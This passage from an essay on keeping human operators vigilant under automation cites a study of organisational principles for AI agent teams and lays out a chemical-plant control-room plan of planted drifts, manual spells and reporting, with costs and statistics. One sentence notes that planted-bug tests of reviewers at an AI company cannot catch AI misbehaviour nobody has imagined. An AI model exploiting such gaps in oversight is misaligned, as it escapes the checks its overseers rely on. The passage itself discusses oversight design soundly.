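*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying lessons from human organisations to teams of AI agents, but stresses that the principles need adapting because agents differ from people. It counts a principle as constructive only if a system performs better on average with it than with a baseline. The experiments on AI coding teams roughly met this standard, and they showed why it is needed, since some of the sensible-sounding arrangements did not reliably help. However, average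 performance on ordinary tasks reveals little about rare disasters.

The objection is strongest against drills and simulators, which depend on somebody having imagined the failure. An AI company can test its reviewers by planting a bug, but it can't plant a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. Reporting small surprises and protecting the people who raise them depend much less on prediction, so they probably transfer best.

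### A plan for one control room

Suppose the chemical plant has automated its cooling and runs three eight-hour shifts a day, with two operators on each. The company leaves emergency shutdown fully automatic. It wants its operators to be able to notice a slowly clogging line and get somebody to clean it. It might choose these practices:

| Practice | Loss it addresses | Sign that it has stopped working |
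|---|---|---|
| Each operator controls the cooling by hand for 20 minutes a shift, at varying times | Attention and skill | Operators find no more planted drifts after a manual spell than before one |
| Two planted drifts a week in the recorded readings that operators review | Attention | The catch rate falls, or stays at 100% all year |
| Shifts overlap by 15 minutes, and the incoming operator predicts the valve's position in two hours | Shared understanding | Predictions are no better than assuming the valve won't move |
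| Two simulator days a year, each with an unfamiliar combination of faults | Skill | Scores improve only on scenarios that operators have met before |
| At most one false alarm a shift, and an expiry date for every disabled alarm | Attention | Operators silence alarms without looking at the readings, or managers renew every expiry date |
| Two-minute reports, with a reply from a named engineer within two weeks | Organisational response | Engineers close reports without changing anything in the plant |

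If reviewing and reporting take another five minutes a shift, the daily practices use 40 minutes of each operator's time. With six operators a day, that is four hours out of 48, or about 8%. The simulator days add roughly another 1%. This is a lot of time for a company that automated to save labour, and managers will be tempted to cut it after a few quiet years.

The planted drifts appear in recorded readings so that nobody moves a real valve because of one. However, this means they test how carefully operators review a recording, and an operator could do that well while neglecting the live screen. It will also take a long time to measure the catch rate precisely. If operators catch about 80% of the drifts, a year's 104 cases would give that rate to within about 8 percentage points either way, and a single quarter's cases only to within about 15. One month's results would be even less precise,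 so a manager shouldn't praise or punish anyone because of them.

Someone outside the control room should collect these figures, since both the operators and their manager want them to look good. Once a year, that person could introduce a drift that develops over several days, sets off no alarm and fits no written procedure, then track the response until the maintenance team receives a work order. If an operator mentions the drift on the first day but the order arrives six weeks later, the company should spend less on control-room vigilance and find out who had the report in the meantime.
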